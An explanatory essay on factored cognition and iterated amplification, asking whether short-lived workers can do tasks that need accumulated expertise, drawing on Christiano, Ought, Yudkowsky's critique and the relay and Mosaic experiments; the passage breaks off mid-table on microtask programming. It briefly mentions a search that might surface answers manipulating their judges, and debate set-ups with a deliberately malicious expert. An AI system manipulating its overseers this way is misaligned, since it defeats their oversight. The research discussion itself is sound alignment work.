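# Tasks that need accumulated expertise which short-lived workers cannot acquire

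## Why divide a problem among workers who each see it only briefly?

Factored cognition means splitting a hard piece of thinking into many small, mostly independent tasks and giving each to a different worker, who has a few minutes for it and doesn't need to know the overall purpose. The worker can be a person or an AI system. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, worked out much of the theory from 2016 on, and the non-profit research group Ought made it its main project in 2018. Both hoped it would help people build very capable AI systems whose reasoning could still be checked by people. From the start, a difficulty with the idea has been that much skilled work depends on hours or years of learning, which a worker who arrives without it can't acquire in a few minutes.

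Ought's project page, *Factored Cognition*, describes a thought experiment in which a person has 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question. That is enough time to look up facts, do calculations and weigh considerations, so the person can answer many questions. A question from an unfamiliar corner of physics, such as what a field theory looks like when supersymmetry is spontaneously broken, is probably out of reach, because the time runs out before the person has learned enough. In the next step, the person can delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of themselves, who also have 15 minutes each but run so fast that their answers come back at once. Each copy can then delegate to 100 copies of its own. These two rounds provide about 2,500 hours of thinking, more than a full working year, though nobody has thought for longer than 15 minutes. Ought wanted to know which tasks, if any, stay out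 of reach however many times the delegation is repeated.

### The workspace and the tree

Andreas Stuhlmüller described a concrete version in a talk that Ought (2018) published as a transcript. The basic unit is a workspace, which holds one question and belongs to one worker. The worker can reply to the question, write notes on a scratchpad, or ask sub-questions. Each sub-question opens a new workspace with a different worker, who sees only that sub-question and may split it again. The workspaces form a decomposition tree. To keep the tree finite, each workspace has a budget, and the worker decides how much of it each sub-question may use.

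Workers have to wait for answers to their sub-questions, which complicates the time limit. If the clock keeps running, the entire tree has only as much time as the person at the top. If the clock stops and the same person later continues, that person gets more thinking time than the rule allows. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* tentatively favors stopping the clock and changing the person as well. One worker handles everything up to the first sub-question, another takes over the workspace when the answer arrives, and anything the first worker had in mind but did not write down is lost. Ought thought this was probably acceptable as long as workers can leave notes. Even a single question may therefore pass through several workers who share only what is written in the workspace.

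Many tasks involve texts too long for workers to send each other in full. A worker cannot ask why the protagonist of a novel crashed the car if the question has to include the whole novel, and cannot delegate the writing of an essay if the essay is too long to send back. Stuhlmüller's solution is the pointer, a short label that stands for something larger. A worker who receives a pointer can expand it to see its contents or pass it on unopened. The contents are usually a little text and some further pointers, so a book becomes a chain that starts with its first few sentences and a pointer to the rest. Workers can then answer a question about the book even though most see only a passage, some see only the label, and none has read the whole book.

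Adding up a list shows how this division works. Suppose the first worker is asked, "What is the sum of list #1?", and the list holds 7, 4 and 8. She expands #1 and finds the number 7 and a pointer, #2, to the rest of the list. She asks, "What is the sum of list #2?" A second worker expands #2, finds 4 and a pointer, #3, and asks the same question about #3. A third finds 8 and a pointer, #4, and asks about #4. A fourth expands #4, finds an empty list and replies 0. The third worker then adds 8 to 0 and replies 8, the second adds 4 and replies 12, and the first adds 7 and replies 19. Each worker sees at most one number from the list and one subtotal. A list of a million numbers would need about a million workers, but each worker's job would be no harder.

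People who follow such rules can carry out any computation, since the scheme is as general as an ordinary programming language. Stuhlmüller concluded that if a tree fails at a problem, it must be because short-lived workers, putting small tasks together, could not come up with the right program. The tree could have run that program if they had. The workers did not have to come up with a program for the list above, because each already knew how to add. A rough numerical estimate is only a little harder, as a worker can ask for upper and lower bounds on each component quantity and then combine them.

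When nobody knows how to split a question, Stuhlmüller would have the worker ask the tree how to do it. The worker first asks what approach to take to problem #1, gets back a pointer to an approach, #2, and then asks for the result of applying #2 to #1. A larger budget for the planning question can change the approach completely, and a worker can also ask how best to plan. He considered this the most important kind of example because a tree that relied on each worker's first idea for dividing a problem would be unlikely to produce very good solutions.

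### Why 15 minutes

Workers have such a short lifetime, meaning the limit on what each can spend on a piece, because the plan was to hand the work over to machines. The tree itself doesn't require it. Ought wanted to train a model to imitate what workers do, which took a large number of recorded actions, each with a full record of the situation in which it was taken. The only concrete way Ought knew to get such data was to break deliberation into many little tasks. Someone who spends a 2,000-hour working year on one problem supplies one example of how to spend a year on a problem, while the same hours split into quarter-hour shifts supply 8,000 examples of how to spend a quarter of an hour.

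Some experimental evidence suggests that small steps take fewer examples to learn than whole solutions. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) trained models on five toy problems, including finding the distance between two points in a network. Ordinary training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples. When the training signal came from splitting questions into easier ones, the system needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to split, depending on the problem, and learned the tasks almost as quickly. But a hand-written algorithm did the splitting, and every problem could be split cleanly. Christiano and his colleagues state that the experiments have no bearing on whether people can divide up interesting real tasks.

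The other reason for the limit is to keep the work from depending on thoughts that nobody writes down. Someone who works on a problem for hours builds up hunches, half-formed pictures and a sense of what is worth trying. These influence later decisions but never reach the page, so they are unavailable to an observer or to a model that learns from the record. If every workspace goes to a new person and closes within 15 minutes, information can pass from one step to the next only through questions, answers and notes. In Stuhlmüller's terms, no unobserved state can accumulate. One can then treat the worker as a function that maps the contents of a workspace to an action.

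The rule also creates a problem, because it excludes the hunches and mental pictures that make up a large part of what people usually mean by expertise. The scheme can use them only if someone manages to write them down.

### Why this might make a system easier to trust

Developers usually train an AI system by rewarding good results, without supervising the reasoning that produces them. Stuhlmüller worried that alignment (whether all of a system's thinking goes towards the task people want help with) is a property of that reasoning, which nobody observes, so good results during training do not establish it. In a tree of recorded steps, people could supervise the thinking as well as the answers, and any bad outcome would have to arise "through a sequence of human-endorsed reasoning steps". He called this far from a guarantee, but a much better starting point.

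Ought kept the argument when language models replaced the human workers. The September 2022 tutorial version of Ought's *Factored Cognition* distinguishes process-based systems, in which people supervise understandable steps, from outcome-based systems, which developers optimise end to end on final results. Dividing up the task makes process-based systems possible.

It is less clear how far the steps can be trusted. Ought's own taxonomy includes the possibility that every worker acts sensibly given what that worker can see, but the overall result is still wrong because nobody sees the whole. A careless reply far down the tree can also spoil the final answer if the workers above do not catch it, and the more workers there are, the more likely it is that one of them makes a mistake. One proposed safeguard is a command that turns the tree itself into an object, which workers can then inspect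 through pointers like any other object. But inspecting a very large computation in 15-minute pieces is the kind of hard problem the tree was meant to solve, and Ought conceded that the safeguard may not work until the tree is already good at such problems.

### From a tree of people to a fast model

A full tree takes too much computation to run for long. If each worker consults just two others, 20 levels take about a million workspaces. To avoid this, Christiano proposes alternating two operations, amplification and distillation.

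Amplification makes a more capable system by letting one agent consult several copies of itself or of an already trained model. The agent splits the question, the copies answer the parts, and the agent combines their answers. Christiano and colleagues note that even if ten agents together do only 10 percent better than one, the model still has something to learn from them.

Distillation trains a fast model to reproduce that slower group's answers without going through its steps. The fast model then replaces the copies in the next round of amplification, so each new group has better assistants than the last.

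These rounds are meant to approach an ideal called HCH, a deliberately recursive abbreviation of "Humans Consulting HCH". Christiano first described it in January 2016. *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018) describes a man called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine, so Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without limit. Christiano offered this as the best precise definition he had of a person's enlightened judgment, though he granted that it had plenty of problems. Nobody could build HCH itself, but it serves as a target for buildable systems.

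Readers of the post asked how such a regress ends. One of them replied that if every Hugh hands his question on unchanged, no copy ever does any work. The regress does end if each Hugh answers what he can and splits only what he cannot. A Hugh who faces a mathematical conjecture might see that he could prove it given three lemmas, and ask for each separately. The copy with the first lemma might ask for three smaller ones, and so on until a copy gets a statement he can prove immediately. The same commenter noted that copies in different branches do not know of each other's work, so they may prove the same useful lemma thousands of times.

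Another reader asked what a limited version could do with ten levels, ten queries per person and one day of thinking each, or about a billion person-days in total. Christiano (posting as paulfchristiano) guessed that it could go roughly "from no calculus to general relativity", at least with pointers, and added that most people were less optimistic. The reader replied that one day is not enough to become fluent in calculus and asked what the people at each level would spend their day doing, but got no answer in the thread.

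His doubt is close to the one that Ought set out to test. A scheme that is safe but much weaker than its rivals would probably go unused, so Stuhlmüller wanted to know whether a large enough tree could outperform every other systematic way of solving problems. To do that, it must at least match one ordinary person, and he first asked whether factored cognition can "recover the ability of a single human working over time" for essentially all important tasks. A person's tenth hour on a problem builds on the previous nine, but a tree's workers each start fresh, even if together they supply ten thousand hours. Among the cases Stuhlmüller picked out as especially hard was a problem from the middle of a mathematics textbook.

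## Which tasks need more learning than a short-lived worker has time for?

Stuhlmüller chose the example of a problem halfway through a mathematics textbook because a reader who gets that far has usually solved many easier problems, and has built up concepts and a feel for which move to try. The reader uses both without spelling them out. In a decomposition tree, the same problem goes to people who haven't worked through the first half of the book and have 15 minutes each to look at it. According to *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a guide to Christiano's scheme, the main question about such a system is whether people who don't understand the material can solve the problem together.

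Stuhlmüller said it wasn't entirely clear to him how they would. He suggested that workers might start by translating the relevant parts of the textbook into explicit statements, stored as nested pointers, so that later workers could ask whether one statement implies another. He noted that this resembles "good old-fashioned AI", the older attempt to write knowledge down as symbols and rules, and admitted that it had failed. He claimed that his approach had the advantage of tolerating absurdly large amounts of computation, because with distillation nobody would have to run the full tree. That removes the limit on how many steps the workers can take, but they still have to know which steps to take, which the reader of the textbook learned from the exercises.

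### Hessian-free optimization, one day at a time

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a harder example in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, a critique published with Christiano's replies. Each agent in the system runs for at most one day. It is clever but starts out knowing little mathematics beyond concrete arithmetic, and it can come to understand algebra by the evening. Yudkowsky asked how any number of such agents could invent Hessian-free optimization for neural networks. He ruled out in advance the answer that the agents might act as parts of a computer running a smarter program that none of them understands.

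Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, until its errors are small. The usual methods compute the gradient, which gives the slope of the error for each weight, and take a step downhill. Newton's method also uses curvature, meaning how quickly those slopes change, and it converges much faster once it is near a good solution. If g is the gradient and H is the Hessian, a table of all the second derivatives, then the step p solves Hp = −g. The problem is that H has an entry for every pair of weights, so a network with a million weights has a Hessian with a trillion entries.

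Hessian-free optimization gets around this because it can solve the equation without writing out H. It needs only the products of H with single vectors, and according to *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016), each product takes only a small multiple of the computation needed for the gradient. The conjugate gradient method, an established procedure, can solve the equation approximately from these products alone. It starts with a guess, uses a product to find out how far off the guess is, corrects it, and repeats. Martens, in *Deep learning via Hessian-free optimization*, applied the idea to deep auto-encoders, networks that learn to compress data and reconstruct it, and beat the results that Hinton and Salakhutdinov had reported on the same tasks in 2006.

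Yudkowsky called his example, Hessian-free optimization, slightly obsolete because nobody used it any more. Each training step generally takes 10 to 100 rounds of the conjugate gradient procedure, and *Meta-Learning with Hessian-Free Approach in Deep Neural Nets Training* (2018) attributes the method's failure to catch on with large networks to this computation. He chose it because it has no simple everyday metaphor. A second derivative can be explained as acceleration, but no similar comparison would let a person without calculus use Hessian-free optimization in an engineering design. Even if one existed, that person would be very unlikely to think of it. To see why the method works, a person has to keep in mind what the Hessian is, why it is unmanageable, and that a procedure exists that doesn't need it. Yudkowsky's agents, who have only just reached algebra when their day ends, don't have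 time to learn this.

Christiano had posed a similar puzzle in 2016. A group of people must write a very good textbook on general relativity, but none of them has learned any calculus and each lasts a single day. There may be no sequence of lessons that could teach such a person relativity in a day. The understanding would then have to be spread over many copies, none of whom understands the theory, and together they would still have to write individual sentences that convey it correctly, which he thought sounded hard. For collaboration between people, he thought the most interesting obstacle to amplification was concepts slightly too complicated for any one copy, so he and his critics had much the same worry.

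### What the hours of study provide

The same difficulty arises outside mathematics. Before a programmer who joins a large software project can safely change much, she has to learn what each module does, which functions the rest of the code depends on, and why some odd-looking line is there. A researcher new to a field has to learn which results people trust, which papers describe the same effect in different terms, and which obvious ideas others have already tried and abandoned. Much of this is written down, and a 15-minute worker could open any one page of it within seconds.

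Scott Alexander's short story *Ars Longa, Vita Brevis* (2017) explains well why that isn't enough. An alchemist asks a soldier why he couldn't become an architect by reading a thousand pages on architecture. The soldier at first supposes that he would have to memorize them. The alchemist lets him take the book to the building site, and the soldier realizes that it wouldn't help, because its contents wouldn't be indexed in his head. Whenever he built a wall, he wouldn't know what to consider, and he would have to search the whole book.

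So part of what a worker learns from study is where things are. A tree can partly make up for the lack of this knowledge, because one worker can write an index for the others. A programmer with a good index can find the function that parses dates without reading the rest of the code, but she still has to suspect that the bug involves dates.

Study also gives people concepts that each combine many facts. Someone fluent with derivatives can think of the Hessian as derivatives of derivatives and go on to the next idea. Someone who isn't has to unpack the phrase into slopes, small changes and pairs of weights, and may lose track of the problem while doing so. A definition is easy to send from one workspace to another, but fluency with it comes from use.

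Practised judgement is harder to pass on. The soldier in the story knows Caesar's histories almost by heart, but he can't glance at a battlefield and tell which lines are about to break, as Caesar could. Alex Zhu's *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* gives a real case. The mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan once heard a puzzle about a street of 50 to 500 houses, numbered from 1 to n. The house numbers on one side of house x have the same total as those on the other side, and the task is to find n and x. Ramanujan replied with a continued fraction that solved the whole class of such problems. Asked how he had done it, he said it was simple and that he had known the minute he heard the question.

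A tree of workers could certainly find the two numbers. The condition reduces to x² = n(n + 1)/2, so 451 workers could each test one value of n, and the worker testing 288 would report that x is 204. But they would not have a continued fraction, or any particular reason to look for one. Ramanujan could not have told them how to find it either, if his own account was complete.

### The time budget

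All of this learning uses up part of the worker's lifetime. Let T be the lifetime and C the catch-up time, which is how long a newcomer needs before they can contribute anything useful to the task. The worker then has T − C left for new work.

If T is 15 minutes and C is 5, each worker has ten minutes left for new work, so the lost time is only a nuisance. If C is 14, each has one minute, and an hour of new work takes 60 workers and 15 hours of labor, even if the work divides neatly into minutes. If C is 20, every worker runs out of time while still reading, no matter how many workers there are. The usual defense of factored cognition, that the tree can be as large as anyone likes, therefore doesn't answer the objection, because adding workers multiplies T − C and only helps when T is greater than C.

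C depends on the worker and the piece of work as well as the subject. A physicist needs less time than a novice, and a question about one equation takes less preparation than a question about a theory. The sum also covers only one lifetime and doesn't show how many workers in a tree need that preparation at all.

In Alexander's story, a student can learn an art ten times as fast as a master discovered it, but nobody can add to it before mastering everything already known. People live 70 years. The first master researches for 70 years and writes a book. The second spends 7 years learning it and 63 on research, which brings the total to 133 years. If K years of research have accumulated, the next student adds 70 − K/10. (The story's total for the third student is wrong; it should be about 190.) Each student adds less than the one before, and the total approaches 700 years but never reaches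 it. By the fiftieth generation a student has about five months left for research at the end of his life, and by the hundredth about a day.

The alchemist's way to raise the ceiling is to write better textbooks. If an editor rewrites the master's notes so that students learn twice as fast, the ceiling rises to 1,400 years. But editors have to understand the notes before they can rewrite them, and that takes most of a lifetime. The alchemists in the story now produce new work only in the last few hours of their lives, so they refuse to spare even seconds to save the king's dying son.

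On these assumptions, the most research that successive workers can accumulate equals one worker's lifetime multiplied by how many times faster learning is than discovery. With the same tenfold advantage, workers who last 15 minutes could accumulate at most 150 minutes of research, however many there are. Workers who last a week could accumulate at most ten weeks.

The soldier objects, and the alchemist concedes the point for architecture, where one architect can study walls while another studies windows, and neither needs to know everything before making a discovery. The ceiling depends entirely on the assumption that the art can't be split. A reader who commented on the story remarked that most relevant fields split up better than alchemy, but wondered whether this was selection bias, since people may have made their progress in the fields that do split. The same reader noted a drawback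 of splitting. If somebody has to carry findings between each pair of branches, the number of such people grows roughly with the square of the number of branches. Ten branches make 45 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950.

### A week or ten minutes

Zhu used the alchemists in an exchange with Christiano under Yudkowsky's critique. He had begun by doubting that anyone could decompose a year of reasoning of the caliber of the mathematician John von Neumann. Christiano answered that you divide up the problem itself, rather than the task of imitating a person who spends a year on it. He said no part of the tree has to correspond to what that person would have been thinking in the third month.

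Zhu accepted the correction but was still worried. His example was the problem of uploading a human mind and running it at 10,000 times normal speed. He argued that however this problem is divided, solving it takes the equivalent of at least a year of general reasoning by a competent scientist, including gathering new knowledge, combining it and drawing further conclusions. If no single worker can hold that knowledge, the reasoning has to happen in the system the workers form, and they become "human transistors" in a machine whose reasoning none of them understands. In his view, nobody knows how to ensure that such a machine reasons safely, so careful workers would refuse to build it and careless ones would build something dangerous.

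Christiano asked whether Zhu really believed that 100,000 scientists, thinking one after another for a week each, couldn't match one scientist thinking for a year. He could imagine believing it about problems that need unusual creativity or complex concepts that people have to manipulate intuitively, or about cases where each worker sees less than 100 bits of input, which is only a few words. He couldn't imagine believing it about uploading a brain. Different people can consider different approaches to that problem. They can evaluate an approach by considering various constraints and steps separately and building models of the relevant phenomena. They can build a model by comparing hypotheses, and test each hypothesis by checking it against many observations. Each division would lose something, but he saw no point at which the work could no longer be divided.

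Zhu agreed with every step of this, and he also thought it plausible that teams of one-week scientists could safely match any human intellectual progress. His doubts began when he replaced the 100,000 scientists with a trillion who think for ten minutes each, even though the second group has nearly ten thousand times as much thinking time in total. Zhu guessed that a worker might need a day or two to take in what others in the tree had already found out. A one-week scientist could do that and still have most of the week left. A ten-minute scientist couldn't, so the knowledge would have to stay spread across many people, none of whom ever holds all of it. Zhu said he hadn't thought very carefully about ten minutes in particular and was more confident about two minutes.

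The worry about transistors concerns safety as much as ability. Christiano had once described to Yudkowsky a system of people who live for a day and pass around one another's phone numbers, with nobody understanding the whole system. Yudkowsky called it a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after John Searle's thought experiment about a man who speaks only English but produces fluent Chinese replies by following written rules. The room may understand Chinese, but the man can't use it to order the food he likes. Yudkowsky argued that good people who operate parts of a calculation similarly can't steer it towards good ends, because if they don't understand Hessian-free optimization, they can't tell what it is being used for.

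Christiano agreed that well-meaning parts don't guarantee a well-meaning whole, but said his case had never relied on such a guarantee. He thought systems go wrong because some process in them is optimizing for the wrong thing, and he hoped to combine weak agents in ways that add ability without adding such a process. He thought whether this is possible depends mainly on how far cognitive work can be divided. A commenter who signed as Eli offered ordinary companies as a more reassuring comparison. Eli said companies accomplish things that no employee could, and rarely go wildly off course because their executives have a fairly good idea of the overall picture. But executives have usually had years to acquire that picture, so the comparison helps Christiano less than it seems to.

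### Knowledge that is too wide to hand over

Vaniver, another commenter, explained why a successor might be unable to take over somebody's work. Some work is easy to hand over. The simplex algorithm, a standard method for finding the best solution under a set of linear constraints, keeps everything it needs in one table, so one worker can advance the table by a step and pass it to another who doesn't know its history. Many other searches have what Vaniver called "wide" state. The person searching has to keep in mind where they are, where they have been, and what they concluded about the places they decided not to go, and it may be impossible to compress all of this into a note.

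His example was a program that searches through possible moves in a game. If the branches are independent, each worker can take one and report back to the worker above. If a discovery in one branch changes how promising another looks, information also has to pass between workers who don't know of each other. Vaniver expected the most interesting scientific and engineering problems to be like this. He could easily picture a scientist who spends a week digesting everything that has happened so far, vanishes before making any progress, and is replaced by another who does the same. In the time budget, this is the case where C equals T.

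Christiano replied that the tree doesn't need links between branches, because a worker who needs a finding from another branch can have that entire branch run again as a sub-question. The waste didn't bother him, since nobody would ever run the full tree. Rerunning the branch gets the finding to the right worker, but that worker still has to understand it within the same few minutes, and Vaniver's complaint was that there may be too much to understand.

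Christiano answered that no one person has to understand all of it. Just as pointers let people work on a book that none of them has read, a theory can be divided among several people. For example, suppose a theory says that reality is the one thing that satisfies both constraint A and constraint B. One person can be responsible for A and another for B, while a third reasons about the pair without looking at what either constraint contains. Christiano said it was an open question whether this works for large bodies of knowledge, and that this was the question he wanted to answer. He asked his critics for examples of any kind of understanding produced by modern science that a group of short-lived people couldn't hold between them and use to answer the questions a long-lived scientist could.

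Yudkowsky once offered calculus as an example, but Christiano didn't accept it. He claimed that people can distribute anything they can formalize, because they can distribute the formal statements. Intuition then helps people reach results faster than the formal rules would, but a tree of workers can take the slower route. This seems right for using calculus, since workers can differentiate a long expression term by term from a sheet of rules without knowing what a derivative is for. The argument seems much weaker for inventing calculus or Hessian-free optimization, because workers can't share the rules until somebody has found them.

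For discoveries, Christiano proposed replacing insight with a search. Workers generate an enormous number of candidate solutions, perhaps of the kinds people tend to suggest, and other workers judge them, as the 451 workers did with Ramanujan's street. The workers then have to recognize a good idea rather than come up with one, which is often easier. But a powerful search may also turn up a candidate that appeals to the judges for bad reasons, or even manipulates them, so the judging has to be secure. He thought the most interesting question was whether workers who each see very little can do this kind of judging too. If recognizing a good answer takes the same years of study as producing it, the search doesn't remove the need for that study.

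### Skills that exist only in a trained brain

Christiano conceded most to an argument from Wei Dai, a computer engineer and persistent critic of his scheme. A translator has seen many English phrases with their French equivalents, and her brain has formed a model that produces one from the other. She may have no access to this model except by reading a sentence and seeing what French comes to mind. If a tree cuts the sentence into pieces so small that no translator sees the whole, it can't use what she knows.

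Christiano worked out an extreme case. Suppose his brain contained a random rule assigning 0 or 1 to every string of bits, and the only way to learn the value for a string was to read him the string at one bit per second. A copy of him who lives for N seconds can handle strings of up to N bits. For a longer string, any number of these copies can only guess, because the values for short strings carry no information about the values for longer ones. Real skills are less arbitrary, but the example proves that one person with enough time can have an ability that no number of shorter-lived copies of that person can match.

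In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano credits Dai with the translation example but proposes to keep breaking tasks down anyway. He accepts that the translations will get worse. After enough rounds, the system may know no French and have only advice such as looking the word up in a dictionary. He calls what remains an "impoverished overseer", someone who can respond only to the billion most common queries. He grants that a single human will be able to solve some problems that groups of these overseers never will, because they lack the expertise.

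He thinks this may be acceptable. The translator's knowledge of French came from data, and the data still exist. With a good policy for using whatever information is available, including dictionaries, texts and human experts, the tree could build up an ability like hers from scratch, so it doesn't have to start with her skill. In his discussion with Zhu, he described this as learning a rule that leads from data to behavior. As a test, he proposed imagining that the person had never trained for the task and asking whether copies of them could still learn to do it.

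Dai wasn't satisfied. The only way he knew for such a tree to equal the best machine translator was for the workers to carry out the machine's calculations by hand, each acting as a "human neuron" and ignoring everything they knew about the meanings of words. Christiano thought they could do better by going from the English text to a representation of its meaning, and from there to French, asking questions like whether a phrase is an idiom, what its parts contribute, and how similar phrases occur in a database. He had often played a game in which somebody names a task that seems impossible to split and he suggests a way to split it, and he found it very hard to get stuck.

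Dai responded that machine learning at the time could learn to translate from pairs of sentences but, as far as he knew, could not learn to apply linguistics well enough to recreate that ability. A tree that translates by explicit analysis would have to learn the harder skill in order to do the easier one, and might fall behind systems that learn to translate directly. Christiano accepted this as a general restriction on his method. His reply to the translation example is therefore sound within that limit, but it replaces the translator's few seconds of thought with something like a linguistics research project done by people who have 15 minutes each.

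### Why it isn't enough that a tree can run any program

The workers in a tree can run any program, including one that translates French or designs an optimizer, but Yudkowsky excluded this solution from his puzzle for two good reasons. First, somebody has to supply the program, and agents who know only arithmetic and a day's algebra don't have it. Second, even if they had it, they would be in the position of what he called an immortal dog trained to operate a Turing machine. The point of using people was that they would understand and endorse the steps, but workers who compute a neural network by hand can check each multiplication without knowing what the network is doing.

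Christiano uses "universal" in a more demanding sense, asking whether enough copies of the impoverished overseer, each doing things that make sense to them, could form groups of any degree of intelligence or would get stuck at some level. If humans are universal in this sense, then some set of simple questions is sufficient for all reasoning, and one could in principle do everything by looking up people's answers in a giant table. Such a set must trivially exist, since it could include every question a person can put into words in a lifetime. That set is too large to help workers who have 15 minutes, and Christiano thinks that finding a small enough one requires a better understanding of intelligence than anyone has. If amplification works well, he put the chance that it will use an explicit set of such questions that people understand at about 50 percent. Otherwise it will rely on something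 messier learned from human behavior.

None of this shows whether workers could, in practice, split the design of Hessian-free optimization into pieces they understand. Christiano responded to Yudkowsky's doubts by proposing to "actually run the experiment", though not on that problem, because inventing algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of the day. Rohin Shah, who summarized the dispute for his newsletter on AI alignment, had a weak intuition that many important tasks don't divide easily, but he also expected experiments to settle the question. Ought has tried one version with people, in a relay experiment.

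In the comments on *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Christiano also saw a good chance that people with moderate training could learn to break up a task like this one into tiny pieces without acting as transistors. He was optimistic about seeing good demonstrations within one or two years. Two years later, a reader asked whether they had appeared. Christiano reported reasonable progress on easier questions, including physics problems that he thought raised the same difficulty, but said it had been much slower than he had hoped. He attributed this mostly to people, institutions and the work of getting things done. He told the reader that others should draw their own conclusions, and that if things didn't look much better after another year, they should count that as further evidence.

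## What happened when people tried hard work in short shifts?

From September to November 2018, Ought had volunteers write programs in relay, each working for ten minutes. Ben Goldhaber ran the experiment, and Buck Shlegeris had the original idea. The tasks came from Project Euler, a website of puzzles that take some mathematical insight and a working program to solve. One of the simpler puzzles is to find how many ways there are to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. The first player got the puzzle, a document for notes and a code editor. After ten minutes, a new player who had seen none of the earlier work took over the notes and the code. The relay ended when somebody computed the right answer, which the website could confirm.

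One of these players working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes for a puzzle, or two to nine turns. The 103 programmers who volunteered worked for 48 hours. They began 40 puzzles, put more than five people on 25 of them, and solved four.

The result is a little less bad than it looks. Forty-eight hours over 40 puzzles comes to 72 minutes each, or about seven turns, and a lone programmer would probably have left some of the harder ones unfinished in that time too. A small number of regular players did much of the work and had to divide their time among all 40. Some of the failures were also near misses. After thirteen turns, the answer to A Scoop of Blancmange was off by only 0.00000001, which the website counts as wrong. Seven people made steady progress on the mathematics of Empty Chairs without finishing it. Prize Strings took only three turns to solve.

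### Forty-one players and one wrong line

In the longest relay, 41 players spent a total of nearly seven hours on a puzzle called Pandigital Step Numbers, which concerns numbers that contain every digit from 0 to 9 and whose neighboring digits always differ by one. The players made a lot of progress. Their program used a row of true-or-false markers to track which digits a number contained, but one line wrongly set the marker for the first digit to false. The mistake was still there when the last player stopped, and it probably contributed to the failure.

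A player could have corrected the line in seconds, but to notice the error, they had to understand both the puzzle and how the program tried to solve it. By then, learning both took more than ten minutes, so the catch-up time C in the time budget was longer than the lifetime T. This problem gets worse as a relay continues, because every useful contribution gives the next player more to read.

One player later described opening a ten-page document that recorded everything people had tried but gave no clear next step. In a few cases, reading took the entire ten minutes and left no time to rephrase the problem for the next person. The same player made the most progress when somebody had already set out a definite next step. One puzzle needed a fast test for whether a number is prime. A programmer can write one in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the puzzle, so C was close to zero,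 but somebody had to understand enough of the puzzle to ask for the test.

The relay mainly tested short lifetimes. The players were programmers, and the puzzles required no knowledge of an existing codebase or research literature. Ought (2018) reported in a progress update that skill varied widely and that some players couldn't have solved these puzzles under any conditions, so it is hard to tell whether splitting the work caused a given failure. New players needed several turns before they stopped trying to solve as much as possible themselves and began to set things up for the next person. Most players were also strangers to each other and couldn't be confident that earlier players hadn't left bugs.

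Goldhaber concluded only that relay with inexperienced players is probably less efficient at Project Euler puzzles than one person working alone. He said "probably" because Ought had not rigorously compared the two. When asked later about the larger question, he said there wasn't much to conclude, since the choice of puzzles, the teams or the software could have caused the result. Ought did not take the experiment further. The relay also differed from a decomposition tree, because every player could see the whole puzzle and the work passed down a single line.

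### The same experiment as a tree

Ought's web app Mosaic was closer to the original proposal, with separate workspaces and sub-questions. In late 2018 Ought held seven one-hour sessions, each with seven to ten people from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organizations. Six sessions used reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college entrance test, and six had time limits, generally 90 seconds per workspace. A question that one person answers in five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours when split across a tree of workspaces, so the groups finished only a few of the questions they started.

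Ought was confident that its participants could learn to answer such questions reliably with more practice and more time per question. It tentatively concluded that factored cognition had been "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard", and thought the sessions had probably not reached the problem's central difficulty.

Ought made several changes that bear on the objection about expertise. It found that 90-second limits made people frantic, and came to prefer limits on text, such as 400 characters in and 400 out, which still restrict what a worker can learn about the question but leave time to think. It also added "oracles", participants with unlimited budgets and all the background, who directly answered the sub-questions that seemed least informative. This is a sensible way to save labor if everyone agrees that a sub-question could be split, but it assumes that the split would have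 succeeded, and it brings in people who have the knowledge that the other workers lack. Ought also wanted roughly the same people to come back each time so that they could build up expertise in splitting questions, even though they started fresh on each workspace.

In March 2019 Ought stopped asking trees to produce answers and asked them to judge answers instead. *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons, including that any task of interesting complexity had needed an extremely large tree. In the new set-up, a judge decides what a critic thought of a music album, but can read at most 650 characters and so never sees the whole review. Two experts who can read all of it offer different answers, one honestly and the other to trick the judge. The judge may ask up to six questions, and each goes to a new judge, who again chooses between an honest and a malicious reply. The experts can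 argue however they like, but they can't misquote the review.

By October 2019 Ought had not shown that this works reliably. In one tree, 22 people completed 195 assignments on 42 sub-questions over more than two months without reaching an answer to the top-level question. To get trees to finish, Ought had the two experts agree on a single branch to dispute and concede the rest. Even skilled participants made careless mistakes, so Ought began to consider giving the same sub-question to several people and taking a vote.

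Ought had also hoped that participants would find good ways of splitting questions as they played to win, but they mostly didn't. Their strategies tended to fit only album reviews and the rules of that game. Ought concluded that a few people had to spend concentrated time on the problem, "not intermittent time here and there", and gave the job to its own staff. This is awkward for the whole approach, because working out how to divide the labor was evidently one of the tasks that needed sustained attention.

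In another experiment, which Ought reported in January 2020, each participant saw only one step of a short, structured argument about a movie review, and not the review itself. The participants could distinguish some valid arguments from invalid ones, because the arguments for false claims contained steps that looked implausible on their own.

In all the review experiments, the judges lacked information that they could have got by reading for a few minutes, and none of them needed years of study to understand an album review. The experiments therefore test whether people can cope with seeing very little, and the large trees suggest that this takes a lot of work even with easy material. The experiments provide almost no evidence about Stuhlmüller's problem from the middle of a textbook.

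### Programming in microtasks

Some software researchers have tried short shifts because the time it takes to learn a project puts off many people who could help. In microtask programming, a developer gets one small job with everything needed to do it, and never has to learn the rest of the project.

Aghayi and LaToza, in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Microtasking on Programming*, compared microtasking with ordinary programming. They randomly assigned 28 developers, with a median of four years' programming experience, to one of the two. All of them had 205 minutes to work on the same small program, the back end of an online shop. Fourteen worked alone with their usual tools, a codebase of about 2,000 lines and a list of nine issues to resolve. The other 14 worked in two groups of seven. In each programming microtask, a developer received the description and code of one function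 and had 15 minutes to find a missing behavior, write a test for it and implement it. If time ran out, the system skipped the microtask. In other microtasks, developers reviewed one another's work. Aghayi and LaToza then checked each finished program against 39 expected behaviors.

| | Working alone | Microtasks, groups of seven |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes until first line of code | 52 | 39 |
| Minutes until first finished task | 164 | 44 |
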